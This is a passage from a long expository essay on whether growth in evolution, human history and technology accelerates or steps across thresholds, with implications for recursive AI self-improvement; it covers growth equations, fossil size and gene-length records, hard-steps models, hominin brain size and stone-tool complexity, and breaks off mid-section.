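# Does Growth Accelerate or Cross Thresholds? Evidence from Evolution, History and Technology, and What It Implies for Self-Improving AI

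## How accelerating growth differs from crossing a threshold

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their successors. The classic argument for it is in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, a prediction that Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes.

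Good described a loop but did not specify how fast it would run. If each machine takes the same time to design and improves on the last by the same percentage, capability grows at a steady rate. If each design takes half as long as the last, many improvements arrive within a short time. The gains could also shrink with each round until the process stalls. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts all of these as recursive self-improvement (RSI), along with cases where humans still do nearly all the work. By this broad definition, RSI has already begun in a small way, since engineers use AI to help write the code of new AI systems.

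No full intelligence explosion has been recorded, so forecasters study past growth in living things, brains, human populations, economies and computer chips, where a similar feedback loop may have been at work. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the economic version of the loop, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. It calls the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with growth that accelerates in this way. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reviews the pre-modern data and is more skeptical, arguing that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well as a long accelerating trend. Further acceleration is the natural guess if one feedback process has been speeding up for millennia, but if growth ran steadily between a few transitions,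 forecasters need to know what caused them and whether another is possible.

### The shapes of growth

One equation covers most of the curves in dispute. Let y be the size of whatever is growing and dy/dt the amount it gains per year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a statistical study of world output, builds on this form:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

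Here s sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size already reached. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B.

If B is zero, the growth rate equals s at every size, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If B is below zero, the growth rate falls as y grows. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with y, and growth is hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which means any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising.

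In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, which is half if B is 1 and about 71% if B is 0.5. These times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many doublings fit into a limited number of years, and the equation then gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. The time left until it is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, or 200 years if B is 0.5 and growth is 1% a year.

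Those numbers are realistic for the world economy, on one reading. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that does research for AI forecasting, estimates that doubling the size of the economy has multiplied its yearly increase by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Exponential growth would have multiplied it by exactly 2. That puts B between 0.5 and 0.75, and the group gets the same wait of about 200 years from a growth rate of 1%.

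The value of B for a loop depends on how the things that are growing affect one another. Bacteria in a fresh dish divide at the same rate however many neighbours they have, so two dishes grow at the same percentage rate whether they are kept apart or poured together, and B is zero. Once food runs short, neighbours slow each other's growth and B turns negative. People can copy each other's inventions, so a useful invention can raise the output of everyone who hears of it. A larger population contains more inventors, and each invention reaches more users. If the extra output supports extra people, the growth rate climbs with the population and B is positive. Roodman takes this contrast from the 1960 paper by von Foerster and colleagues that notoriously forecast an infinite human population.

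Double exponential growth lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. No value of B produces it, because it follows a different equation, dy/dt = k·y·log y. The growth rate is then k·log y, so the logarithm of y grows exponentially, and y is the exponential of an exponential. Ord suggests that a loop might work like this if y counts AI researchers who improve AI, and each one becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because colleagues' findings help a little. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, but that series has no finite sum, so there is no date by which all the doublings are over.

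Growth can be superexponential without leading to a singularity, though this is easy to miss in practice. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord points out that this growth is superexponential, but if the same pattern went on forever, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite at every date.

Few people who use hyperbolic equations believe that growth will actually become infinite on the predicted date. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) treats a finite-time singularity as a sign that the system will change regime before that date, and compares the change to matter passing from one state to another. Roodman looks for what the equation leaves out, such as the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. A hyperbola can still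 be the best description of a process over many doublings before it stops fitting.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on how it is measured. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of measure matters more for intelligence, which has no agreed unit, than for population, where historians agree on what doubling means.

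### Three kinds of threshold

"Threshold" can refer to at least three different events in a growth record.

The mildest kind of threshold is a jump in level. The quantity rises once, over a short period, and then resumes its old growth rate. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where exponential growth is a straight line, this looks like two parallel lines, the second higher than the first. The arrival of potatoes and maize in the Old World after 1500 may have had partly this effect on population. Garfinkel suspects that their arrival was a fluke that hides the underlying trend in those centuries, but allows that it could equally count as a product of technological progress.

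A step in the growth rate has far larger consequences. The rate rises and then holds, so the line on the logarithmic chart bends once and stays steeper. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes all of human history this way, as a series of "growth modes" such as farming and industry. Each mode is a long period of roughly exponential growth with its own doubling time. Hanson suggests that the steps occur because some ways of growing may be impossible until an economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology.

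A step can also appear without any sudden event. Suppose most of an economy doubles every 1,000 years, but a small sector doubles every 50. If the sector starts at a thousandth the size of the rest, it overtakes the rest after a little more than 500 years. From then on the total grows at nearly the sector's pace, even though neither part's growth rate has changed.

A feedback loop can also pass a critical strength, beyond which growth starts to accelerate. In the growth equation this happens when B rises through zero, for instance because the benefits of shared inventions come to outweigh the drawbacks of crowding. It can also happen with B fixed and positive, if the system suffers losses. Suppose knowledge and equipment decay by a constant percentage d each year, so that the growth rate is s·y^B − d. Below a certain size, losses exceed gains and y shrinks. Above that size, y grows, which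 raises its growth rate further.

Roodman twice simulated an economy of this sort, with technology, capital, population and education all feeding one another. Population started at 1 in both runs. The other three inputs started at 0.03107 in the first run and 0.03117 in the second, a difference of about a third of one percent. The first economy fell into a poverty trap. The second stayed near standstill for a very long time and then exploded around 1800, a date Roodman had arranged by choosing the starting value. Both runs used the same equations, which did not change in 1800.

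The second economy crossed a threshold and also accelerated, so both descriptions fit a system like this. Accelerating growth can also be part of a step. Ord sketches a path for AI on which progress starts at a steady human pace, speeds up as AI shortens each round of research, and settles at a much faster steady rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter. The middle stretch alone would look like accelerating growth, but the whole path would look like a step from a distance.

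Dating the moment at which feedback becomes strong enough is difficult even in principle. *Change Point Detection and Mean-Field Dynamics of Variable Productivity Hawkes Processes* (2025) analyses models in which each event can set off further events, as one infection leads to others. Once an event triggers one or more others on average, the process becomes explosive. Just after the crossing, however, the path is almost a straight line and events are few, so the data carry little information about when the new regime began. (Infections that multiply at a constant rate above that point still grow only exponentially. For the growth rate itself to climb, the feedback has to strengthen as the numbers rise.)

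### Telling the two apart: a worked example

Two invented histories, both starting at a value of 1 in year 0, illustrate the difference. Series A doubles every 1,000 years until it crosses a threshold in 1750, then every 50 years. Series B takes 1,000 years to double the first time, 500 the second, 250 the third, and so on, so all its doublings happen within 2,000 years. Series B is a hyperbola, the growth equation with an exponent B of 1, and its value in any year is 2,000 divided by the number of years left until 2000. Ord recounts a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff with the same pattern on a much shorter timescale. If computers did the research that makes computers faster, and their speed first doubled in two years, it would double again in one year and then in six months, reaching the singularity four years after the start.

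| Year | Series A | Series B | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 1000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| 1500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.07% | 0.20% |
| 1750 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 0.07%, then 1.4% | 0.40% |
| 1850 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 1.4% | 0.67% |
| 1950 | 54 | 40 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 94 | 200 | 1.4% | 10% |

Suppose that historians have estimates only for the years 0, 1000, 1500 and 1850. The two series agree exactly on the first two dates and to within about 1% on the last. For 1500, an estimate of 3.4, plus or minus 25%, fits both. Real margins are often wider. In a database that Roodman draws on, the uncertainty of world population figures is 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

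Growth rates are even more uncertain than levels, because each one depends on two uncertain figures. If the estimate for the year 1000 also has a margin of 25%, average growth between 1000 and 1500 could be anything from almost zero to 0.2% a year. That range includes both series A's constant 0.07% and series B's average of 0.14% over those centuries.

A decent estimate for 1750 would be enough to tell the two series apart, since they stand at 3.4 and 8.0 in that year. More generally, the most useful evidence is the growth rate within each period, especially before the supposed switch. The rate in series A is flat for 1,750 years, while in series B it has quadrupled by 1500, long before anything on an ordinary chart looks like a take-off. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out that a hyperbola has no take-off date, because its growth rate climbs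 smoothly throughout.

Simple charts can show this difference. According to *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018), the logarithms of exponential growth form a straight line, and the reciprocals (1 divided by each value) of hyperbolic growth form a falling straight line, as long as the data are good and cover a wide range. The reciprocals of series B fall evenly from 1 in year 0 to zero in 2000. Hanson plots the growth rate against the level, which doesn't require guessing a singularity date first. On that chart, series A would form two flat steps and series B would form a slope.

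The test is inconclusive when applied to real population figures up to 1700. Garfinkel's estimate of the exponent corresponding to B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both exponential growth (an exponent of zero) and considerable acceleration. He added that the population figures are too unreliable for the result to be strong evidence either way. *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (2026) distinguishes growth at a constant percentage rate from two patterns that applied researchers often confuse with it: the accumulation of random shocks, and the irregular acceleration typical of speculative bubbles.

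Breaks in the fit are another kind of evidence, but an analyst can miss a real break or see one that isn't there. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that any curve "fits" any record, even the Manhattan skyline, if the analyst doesn't say how the errors should behave. He suggests checking whether the errors scatter at random. If actual values lie above the curve for a long run of dates and then below it for another, the curve has the wrong shape. A smooth hyperbola drawn through series A would fail this way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, warned of the opposite mistake. He found that two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted simulated histories that were continuous but noisy. A splice has more numbers to adjust. Series A needs four (a starting level, two growth rates and a switch date), whereas a hyperbola needs three. A switch date is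 also more convincing when it comes from independent evidence than when the analyst picked it by looking for the bend.

The hardest test to cheat is forecasting data that were not used in the fit. An analyst who fitted both curves to the record up to 1850 would predict 54 and 40 for 1950, which are still too close to distinguish with a margin of 25%. The predictions for 1990, 94 and 200, are far enough apart. Roodman ran a version of this test on his own accelerating model, comparing each figure for world output with the model's prediction from earlier figures alone. Output was higher than predicted in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been lower than predicted since 1960. Even a run of successful forecasts would not settle whether a singularity exists, because, as Ord shows, that depends on how growth behaves at levels nobody has yet observed.

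## The history of life before humans

Life has existed on Earth for at least 3.5 billion years. For almost half of that time every organism was a prokaryote, a small cell without a nucleus, like today's bacteria. Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, came next. Large animals appeared only within the last 600 million years, and humans within the last few hundred thousand. Judged by these milestones, change seems to accelerate.

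Whether evolution accelerated depends on the measure, because it has no agreed unit of progress. Biologists have measured narrower things, such as the size of the largest organisms, gene length, the variety of marine animals and the dates of the main innovations.

### The major transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a list of eight "major transitions" in evolution. Such a transition changes how living things store and transmit information, and it often joins things that could once reproduce alone into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole, according to the summary in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025).

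Natural selection acts on whatever varies and reproduces, so each merger created a new unit for it to act on. Before chromosomes existed, a gene could spread by copying itself faster than its neighbours. Once many genes sat on one chromosome, the cell copied them together, and a gene spread best by helping the whole set. The eukaryotic cell most likely began as a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a member of another group of prokaryotes. The bacterium's descendants can no longer live alone, so selection acts on the combined cell. With multicellular life, selection moved from single cells to bodies whose cells cooperate. In ants and bees, it moved from individual insects to colonies, where most workers never breed.

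The last transition on the 1995 list was the step from primate societies to human societies with language. Language gave people a second way to pass on information, alongside genes, but it did not combine free-living individuals into a larger reproducing unit. Michael Herron's 2021 revision of the list omits this transition.

It is hard to calculate a speed from either list, partly because some of the transitions happened many times. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that multicellular life arose independently more than 40 times. For complex multicellularity, with specialised tissues, *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* (2024) gives only six or seven origins. The simple multicellular fossils in that paper are about as old as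 the oldest known eukaryotes, while animals appeared roughly a billion years later. The gap between the first eukaryotes and multicellular life was therefore either very short or very long, depending on whether simple multicellular organisms count.

### The largest organisms

Body size can at least be measured in standard units. For *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (2009), Payne, Boyer and colleagues searched the literature and asked specialists for the largest known fossils from each division of geological time. They estimated each organism's volume by treating it as a simple shape, such as a cone or an ellipsoid. The database has only 93 entries, but each one gives an upper limit on the size of many other known fossils. For example, if experts agree on the largest ammonite ever found, every other ammonite collected was smaller.

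The maximum volume of organisms rose by about 16 orders of magnitude. About three quarters of that rise happened in two jumps of about six orders of magnitude each, which together took up about a fifth of life's history. The first, around 1.9 billion years ago, came with the earliest large fossils that are probably eukaryotes. Maximum size then stayed roughly level for about a billion years. The second jump ran from 600 to 450 million years ago, as multicellular animals grew from soft-bodied seabed creatures to giant relatives of the squid.

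Maximum size has grown much more slowly since the second jump. During that jump, maximum volume grew tenfold about every 25 million years, and since then each tenfold increase has taken about 150 million years. The largest living organism, the giant sequoia, has about a thousand times the volume of the largest animal of 450 million years ago. If growth had kept accelerating, it would have been fastest in the most recent period. The record looks more like two jumps in level, although maximum size has grown somewhat faster since the second jump than it did during the long plateau before it.

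The biologist John Tyler Bonner had earlier plotted the same history as a smooth rise, though without tying his points to particular fossils. Lineages drifting at random towards larger or smaller sizes would be expected to produce a smooth rise. From a tiny starting point, the maximum size would grow with the square root of time, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Payne and colleagues reject a single such drift because it can't produce a billion-year plateau followed by a burst.

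The date of the first jump is less certain than its size. The date depends on *Grypania*, a coiled fossil that some researchers interpret as a tangle of microbial filaments. If they are right, the jump moves to about 1.6 billion years ago, when undisputed eukaryotes of similar size appear, but it remains about as large. Patchy fossil collecting could shift any one maximum size by a factor of ten or even a hundred, which is small compared with a millionfold jump.

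Better-organised cells and bodies made the jumps possible, but they don't explain when they happened. When Payne and colleagues wrote, the oldest accepted multicellular eukaryote was a red alga about 1.2 billion years old, so the second jump came some 600 million years after the multicellularity it needed. The Chinese fossils lengthen that delay to a billion years. Both jumps roughly coincided with rises in atmospheric oxygen, which large bodies need a lot of.

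A laboratory experiment suggests how too little oxygen could have kept organisms small. In *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (2021), clusters of yeast evolved for about 800 generations under different oxygen levels. Larger clusters evolved readily when the yeast could not use oxygen at all or had plenty of it, but not at levels in between. At those intermediate levels, oxygen helps the cells it reaches, but it doesn't reach the middle of a big cluster. Mills and colleagues point out that the ancestors of animals may have avoided this limit because they probably had beating hairs that could drive water through a colony.

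### Genes that outgrew their proteins

In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) measured the lengths of almost 150 million genes in 33,627 genomes from across the tree of life. Within nearly every species, gene lengths follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Repeated multiplication by random factors produces this pattern, and several known mutations, such as those that duplicate part of a gene, lengthen genes in proportion to their current length.

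A model built on that idea makes average gene length grow exponentially:

L(t) = 554 · e^(0.00101·t)

Here L is in base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, and t is in millions of years since the last common ancestor of all living things, which the team places 3.6 billion years ago. The doubling time is constant at about 690 million years. To check the model, the team plotted the average gene length of groups such as bacteria, fungi and birds against the date at which each split from the human lineage. The model accounted for 79% of the variation.

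Unlike genes, proteins stopped getting longer on average past a certain point. Bacterial genes consist almost entirely of code for proteins, with three base pairs for each amino acid (the units that make up proteins), so genes and proteins lengthen together. Among the 6,519 species for which the team had both gene and protein data, this held up to an average gene length of about 1,500 base pairs. Beyond that, average protein length stayed near 500 amino acids, and genes grew by adding DNA that doesn't code for protein. Human genes average 68,287 base pairs, so by this rule about 98% of a typical one is noncoding. The change begins abruptly at the critical length, but the noncoding share then rises continuously from zero. Physicists call this a second-order phase transition.

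Muro and colleagues suggest that longer useful proteins became too hard for evolution to find, because the number of possible proteins grows exponentially with length. Noncoding DNA offered another way to add complexity, since it helps cells to control their genes and to make several proteins from one gene. As evidence, they divide the time taken to reach each gene length by that length, and show that this ratio peaks at 1,500 base pairs. The peak is limited evidence, because anything that grows exponentially has one when it reaches e (about 2.718) times its starting size, and 2.718 times the starting length of 554 base pairs is about 1,506. The levelling-off of protein length is better evidence, because it is visible without any dates.

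Other measures also differ between prokaryotes and eukaryotes. In *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life*, Nevers, Glover and colleagues (2023) found a median protein length of 270 amino acids in bacteria and 353 in eukaryotes, a small difference compared with that in gene length. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends in the Growth of Organismal Complexity?* (2026) reports that doubling genome size is associated with nearly twice as many genes in prokaryotes, but only about 25% more in eukaryotes.

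On this account, gene length kept growing at the same rate after the threshold, but the added material was different. The dating is less certain. The formula reaches 1,500 base pairs about 2.6 billion years ago, which is within the range that some genetic studies give for the first eukaryotes but roughly a billion years before their oldest clear fossils. The whole history is also reconstructed from species alive today, which Muro and colleagues compare to judging a race from its photo finish. The fit is also loose at the recent end, where the formula gives about 21,000 base pairs for the present, a third of the human average. The gap could reflect some late acceleration or just the peculiarities of one lineage.

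### Diversity in the sea

The strongest claim of hyperbolic growth before humans comes from counts of marine fossils. In *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend*, Markov and Korotayev (2007) found that a hyperbola fitted the diversity of marine animals over the past 540 million years much better than an exponential or a logistic curve (an exponential that levels off as space runs out). The project began at a 2005 conference where Korotayev showed a diagram of China's population between 700 BCE and 1851 and Markov showed one of marine diversity.

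For diversity to grow hyperbolically, groups of animals must raise one another's growth rates. Korotayev, Markov and Grinin propose in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* that diversity makes communities more complex, which in turn fosters diversity. A coral reef, for example, houses animals that could not live on bare sand. This feedback would be the biological counterpart of the loop between population and technology.

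The same kind of record can also look like a series of periods of steady growth. In *Dynamics of the Marine Faunal Diversity in the Phanerozoic*, Markov (2001) measured diversity by the total duration of genera (groups of related species) and found four periods of straight-line growth, separated by crises. The slope of each period was steeper than the last by about the same factor. Straight segments that steepen in this way are hard to tell from a smooth accelerating curve, especially when there are only four.

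Uneven sampling is a bigger difficulty. Palaeontologists have collected more from some periods than from others, and young rocks are generally more plentiful and better preserved than old ones. Suppose that a sea always contains 1,000 equally common species. A random collection of 500 fossils from an early period would include about 390 of the species, and 5,000 fossils from a later period would include about 990. The number of species found would rise about two and a half times even though diversity hadn't changed.

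Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, tried to remove this bias with a new dataset representing 3.5 million specimens. With older counting methods, they reproduced the familiar steep rise of the last 145 million years or so. With standardised sampling and more robust counts, they found only a modest rise, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. Diversity in the last 23 million years was less than twice what it had been nearly 400 million years earlier. Less than one doubling is too little growth to show whether doublings come faster over time, so the case for a hyperbola depends heavily on trusting the uncorrected counts.

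### Chance or oxygen

If life advanced in steps, one influential explanation for their timing is chance. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually took about as long, that would be a strange coincidence. Carter favored the remaining possibility, that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. In that case, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do mostly produce them late.

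His model has several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the time available. If n of them must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as t^n. With four steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 16 times as likely to complete them all. On planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are far harder than others. A very unlikely event is about equally unlikely in every million years, so the dates of the steps on these planets resemble n points scattered at random along the habitable period. On average these points leave equal gaps, including a last gap of 1/(n+1) of the period between the final step and the end. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left for complex life out of a little over five billion, which suggests about four hard steps.

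Five popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues dated each by its least disputed evidence and found gaps averaging 0.84 billion years. The longest were only two to three times the shortest. That is poor support for acceleration, and at first sight good support for Carter. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average. If chance alone divided the time between five such steps, the longest of the four gaps would take up about 52% of it on average and the shortest about 6%, so the real dates are more regular than the model would lead one to expect. (The candidates also come from a longer menu, which leaves room for choosing a tidy set.)

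Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They started by treating every power of ten as equally likely for a step's expected duration, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then updated on the dates of the steps, allowing for the fact that only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to study them. A step that took a billion years probably wasn't one that normally takes a million, but because of this selection effect, it could easily be one that normally takes a trillion. Using a model with three steps, they found a probability of over 99% that intelligent life had less than a 1% chance of evolving on Earth in time.

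Much of that comes from the starting assumptions, which already gave the same conclusion a 73% probability. The paper acknowledges this. It calculates that capping each step at 40 billion years would leave a 10% probability that the odds were better than one in ten, but argues that nobody knows enough to justify a cap that low. Evidence that any step had happened twice independently would be more decisive, because it would show that the step is not astronomically rare.

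Mills and colleagues think the steps may have been likely all along but could not happen until conditions on Earth allowed them, which would explain why humans appeared so late. Oxygen stayed at trace levels for about the first half of Earth's history and settled near modern levels only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of that history had passed. People living at the highest altitudes get by on slightly more than half of today's oxygen level, and open fires need almost 88% of it.

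Something else would then have to explain why each step happened only once. Similar lineages may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first to arrive may have filled the available niches and kept the others out. Biologists long thought that cells had acquired photosynthetic compartments from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago. Then they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that they had existed.

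*The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity were synchronous with the rise in oxygen* (2023) supports a link between oxygen and complexity, using cell types, gene numbers and genome sizes reconstructed across a family tree of more than 137,000 species. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* (2026) describes a looser link. Oxygen widened the range of possible life, but organisms responded late, partly because the oceans remained low in oxygen. *Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* (2010) rejects environmental triggers for the greatest innovations, arguing that the difficulty of each transition and the lack of suitable ancestors delayed them.

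Oxygen also cannot explain the first two candidates, since life and photosynthesis both began without it. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a rival to the hard-steps model that astronomers could test, not a refutation. If most old Earth-like planets have oxygen-rich air, the early steps can't have been very hard. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for late oxygen in their model, quick steps became more plausible, but the probability that the odds were worse than one in a trillion stayed above 60%.

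Life produced the rising oxygen, so this history did include a feedback loop. The loop worked through slow changes in air, sea and rock, and it removed obstacles one at a time. Neither side's explanation requires evolution to have sped itself up.

### Lists of milestones

In a separate tradition, writers place biological and human events on one timeline and find that the intervals between them shrink. Roodman traces this tradition to François Meyer, who proposed a law of accelerating evolution in 1947. For human history, Meyer relied on four upswings, dated 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each gap after the first is roughly 40% as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, the next upswing would come around 2010, and infinitely many would occur before about 2180. The pattern is fragile, because adding the printing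 press, around 1450, splits the last gap into two nearly equal gaps of 350 and 300 years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis later compiled much longer lists that reach back to the origin of life and beyond. These lists have the same selection problem. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely, so the lists include the rise of mammals but might omit an equally large change among ancient microbes.

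An invented history shows how much this can matter. Suppose that exactly one notable event happened every million years, without any change of pace, and that a list-maker picks 11 of them, each half as old as the last. Some of the choices look like this:

| Age of chosen event (million years) | Gap to the next chosen event (million years) | Events left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 511 |
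| 512 | 256 | 255 |
| 64 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each gap is half as long as the one before, although nothing sped up. Kurzweil's best-known chart of this kind plots the gap after each event against the event's age, on logarithmic axes. This list would form a straight line on that chart, just as a real acceleration towards the present would. Less regular lists tend to slope the same way, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age.

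A logarithmic time axis also hides detail. It gives equal width to equal ratios, so the billion years in which maximum body size hardly changed, from 1.6 to 0.6 billion years ago, get the same width as the decade from 16 to 6 years ago. Roodman plots world output on similar axes, with time measured in years before 2050, and remarks that the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to gentle undulations.

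We can detect the bias by imagining someone making the list at another time. A list-maker 500 million years ago with the same habits would have found events speeding up towards their own day, but a true hyperbola would have the same end date whenever the list was made. Modis pooled lists from many people, which evens out their individual tastes, but they all lived in the present and could share a preference for recent events. A safer method is to fix the criterion first and then count everything that meets it, as Payne and colleagues did with size.

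Human history would still look fast by such a standard, since cities and railways appeared within a few thousand years. Korotayev and colleagues point out that animals don't genetically pass on what they learn or acquire during their lives, whereas societies borrow inventions from one another and can change deliberately. Bacteria do swap useful genes, much as societies share inventions, but more complex organisms have largely lost that ability, so a bird can't copy a better wing from another species. Before some animals began to learn from each other, there were few ways for a larger population to make all its members improve faster.

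## Human brain size and stone tools

Hominins (humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage) took learning from one another much further than any other group of animals. Their skulls record about seven million years of brain growth, and their stone tools 3.3 million years of technology. Brain growth seems to have sped up over time. The tools stayed simple for most of the record and then became much more elaborate, which looks more like a threshold.

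People cite both patterns in the debate about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, used brain growth to argue that intelligence does not get sharply harder to improve as it increases. Several critics reply that humans owe their technology more to culture than to better brains.

### Seven million years of skulls

The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age, a little over two doublings. Most of the growth came after *Australopithecus*, an ape-like hominin of around three million years ago that had a brain of about 450 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. On these figures, brains grew by about 6.5% per million years before then and by nearly 50% per million years afterwards.

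Those averages may have risen partly because hominin bodies also grew, since bigger animals tend to have bigger brains. The averages also don't show whether brains grew within each species over time or stayed the same size until a new, larger-brained species split off.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). They collected 285 measurements of brain volume and 431 estimates of body mass. Related species resemble each other, so their skulls are not independent evidence. To allow for this, the team built a family tree from DNA, fossil dates and 391 features of skulls and teeth. The true tree is unknown, so they ran each analysis on 1,000 plausible versions, varying the dates and disputed species labels between runs.

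They then divided each skull's date into the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average. A skull 1.2 million years old, from a species whose skulls average one million, would count as 200,000 years early. If brains grew within species, later skulls should be larger than earlier ones of the same species. If brains grew when new species split off, species with later average dates should have larger brains, regardless of any change within each species.

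The team found that brain size increased within species. Differences in brain size between species were correlated with body mass, and once the model accounted for body mass, the species' dates explained none of the remaining differences. This counts against the idea that brain size jumped when new species appeared and stayed level in between.

The growth was also faster in later species. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues worked with the logarithm of brain size, so steeper slopes in later species mean superexponential growth. The correlation between a species' slope and its date was 0.74. However, the increase was uneven. A model that gave each species its own slope fitted better than one in which the slopes followed a steady trend, even after a penalty for complexity.

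*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also supports the acceleration. It measured how far each hominin's brain exceeded the size predicted without any hominin data. By the usual conversion of its fit scores, an accelerating trend is about 18 times as well supported as one at constant speed.

The fossil record is thin for such fine distinctions. The 285 skulls belong to 21 species, fewer than 14 per species on average, and 184 had no body mass figure of their own. The team gave each of these a value drawn at random from the range for its species, matching by period and region where there were enough fossils. Random values obscure any link between brain and body size within a species, so if later members of a species had larger bodies, some of the apparent growth in relative brain size could really be growth in body size. A different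 way of filling the gaps gave the same results, which is reassuring but doesn't make up for the missing data.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes less smooth growth, with long periods in which brains did not grow, sometimes across the whole Old World. It also reports that human brains have shrunk since their Stone Age peak, so the acceleration had ended by then. Brain size doubled only twice before that peak, which is enough to show that growth sped up but too little to identify which accelerating curve it followed.

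Brain size is also only a rough guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Tools are closer to what most people mean by technological progress. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when toolmakers came to depend on cumulative culture, which is know-how built up over generations that no single person could invent alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* compares this process to a ratchet, because each generation builds on earlier work instead of starting again.

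The measure of complexity is the number of "procedural units", or distinct techniques, used to make a tool. Turning the stone between blows is one unit, and switching to a soft hammer is another. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), the dissertation that preceded the article, lists 33 possible techniques. Each counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it.

To estimate what hominins could have managed without cumulative culture, the researchers looked at other primates and at experiments with inexperienced or random stone-knapping. Chimpanzees that crack nuts use two units, a hammer and an anvil. Others use up to six units to fray and trim sticks and fish for termites with them. In one experiment described by Paige, a knapper struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone, with no final shape in mind. The results included objects much like handaxes, and the longest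 sequence had five units.

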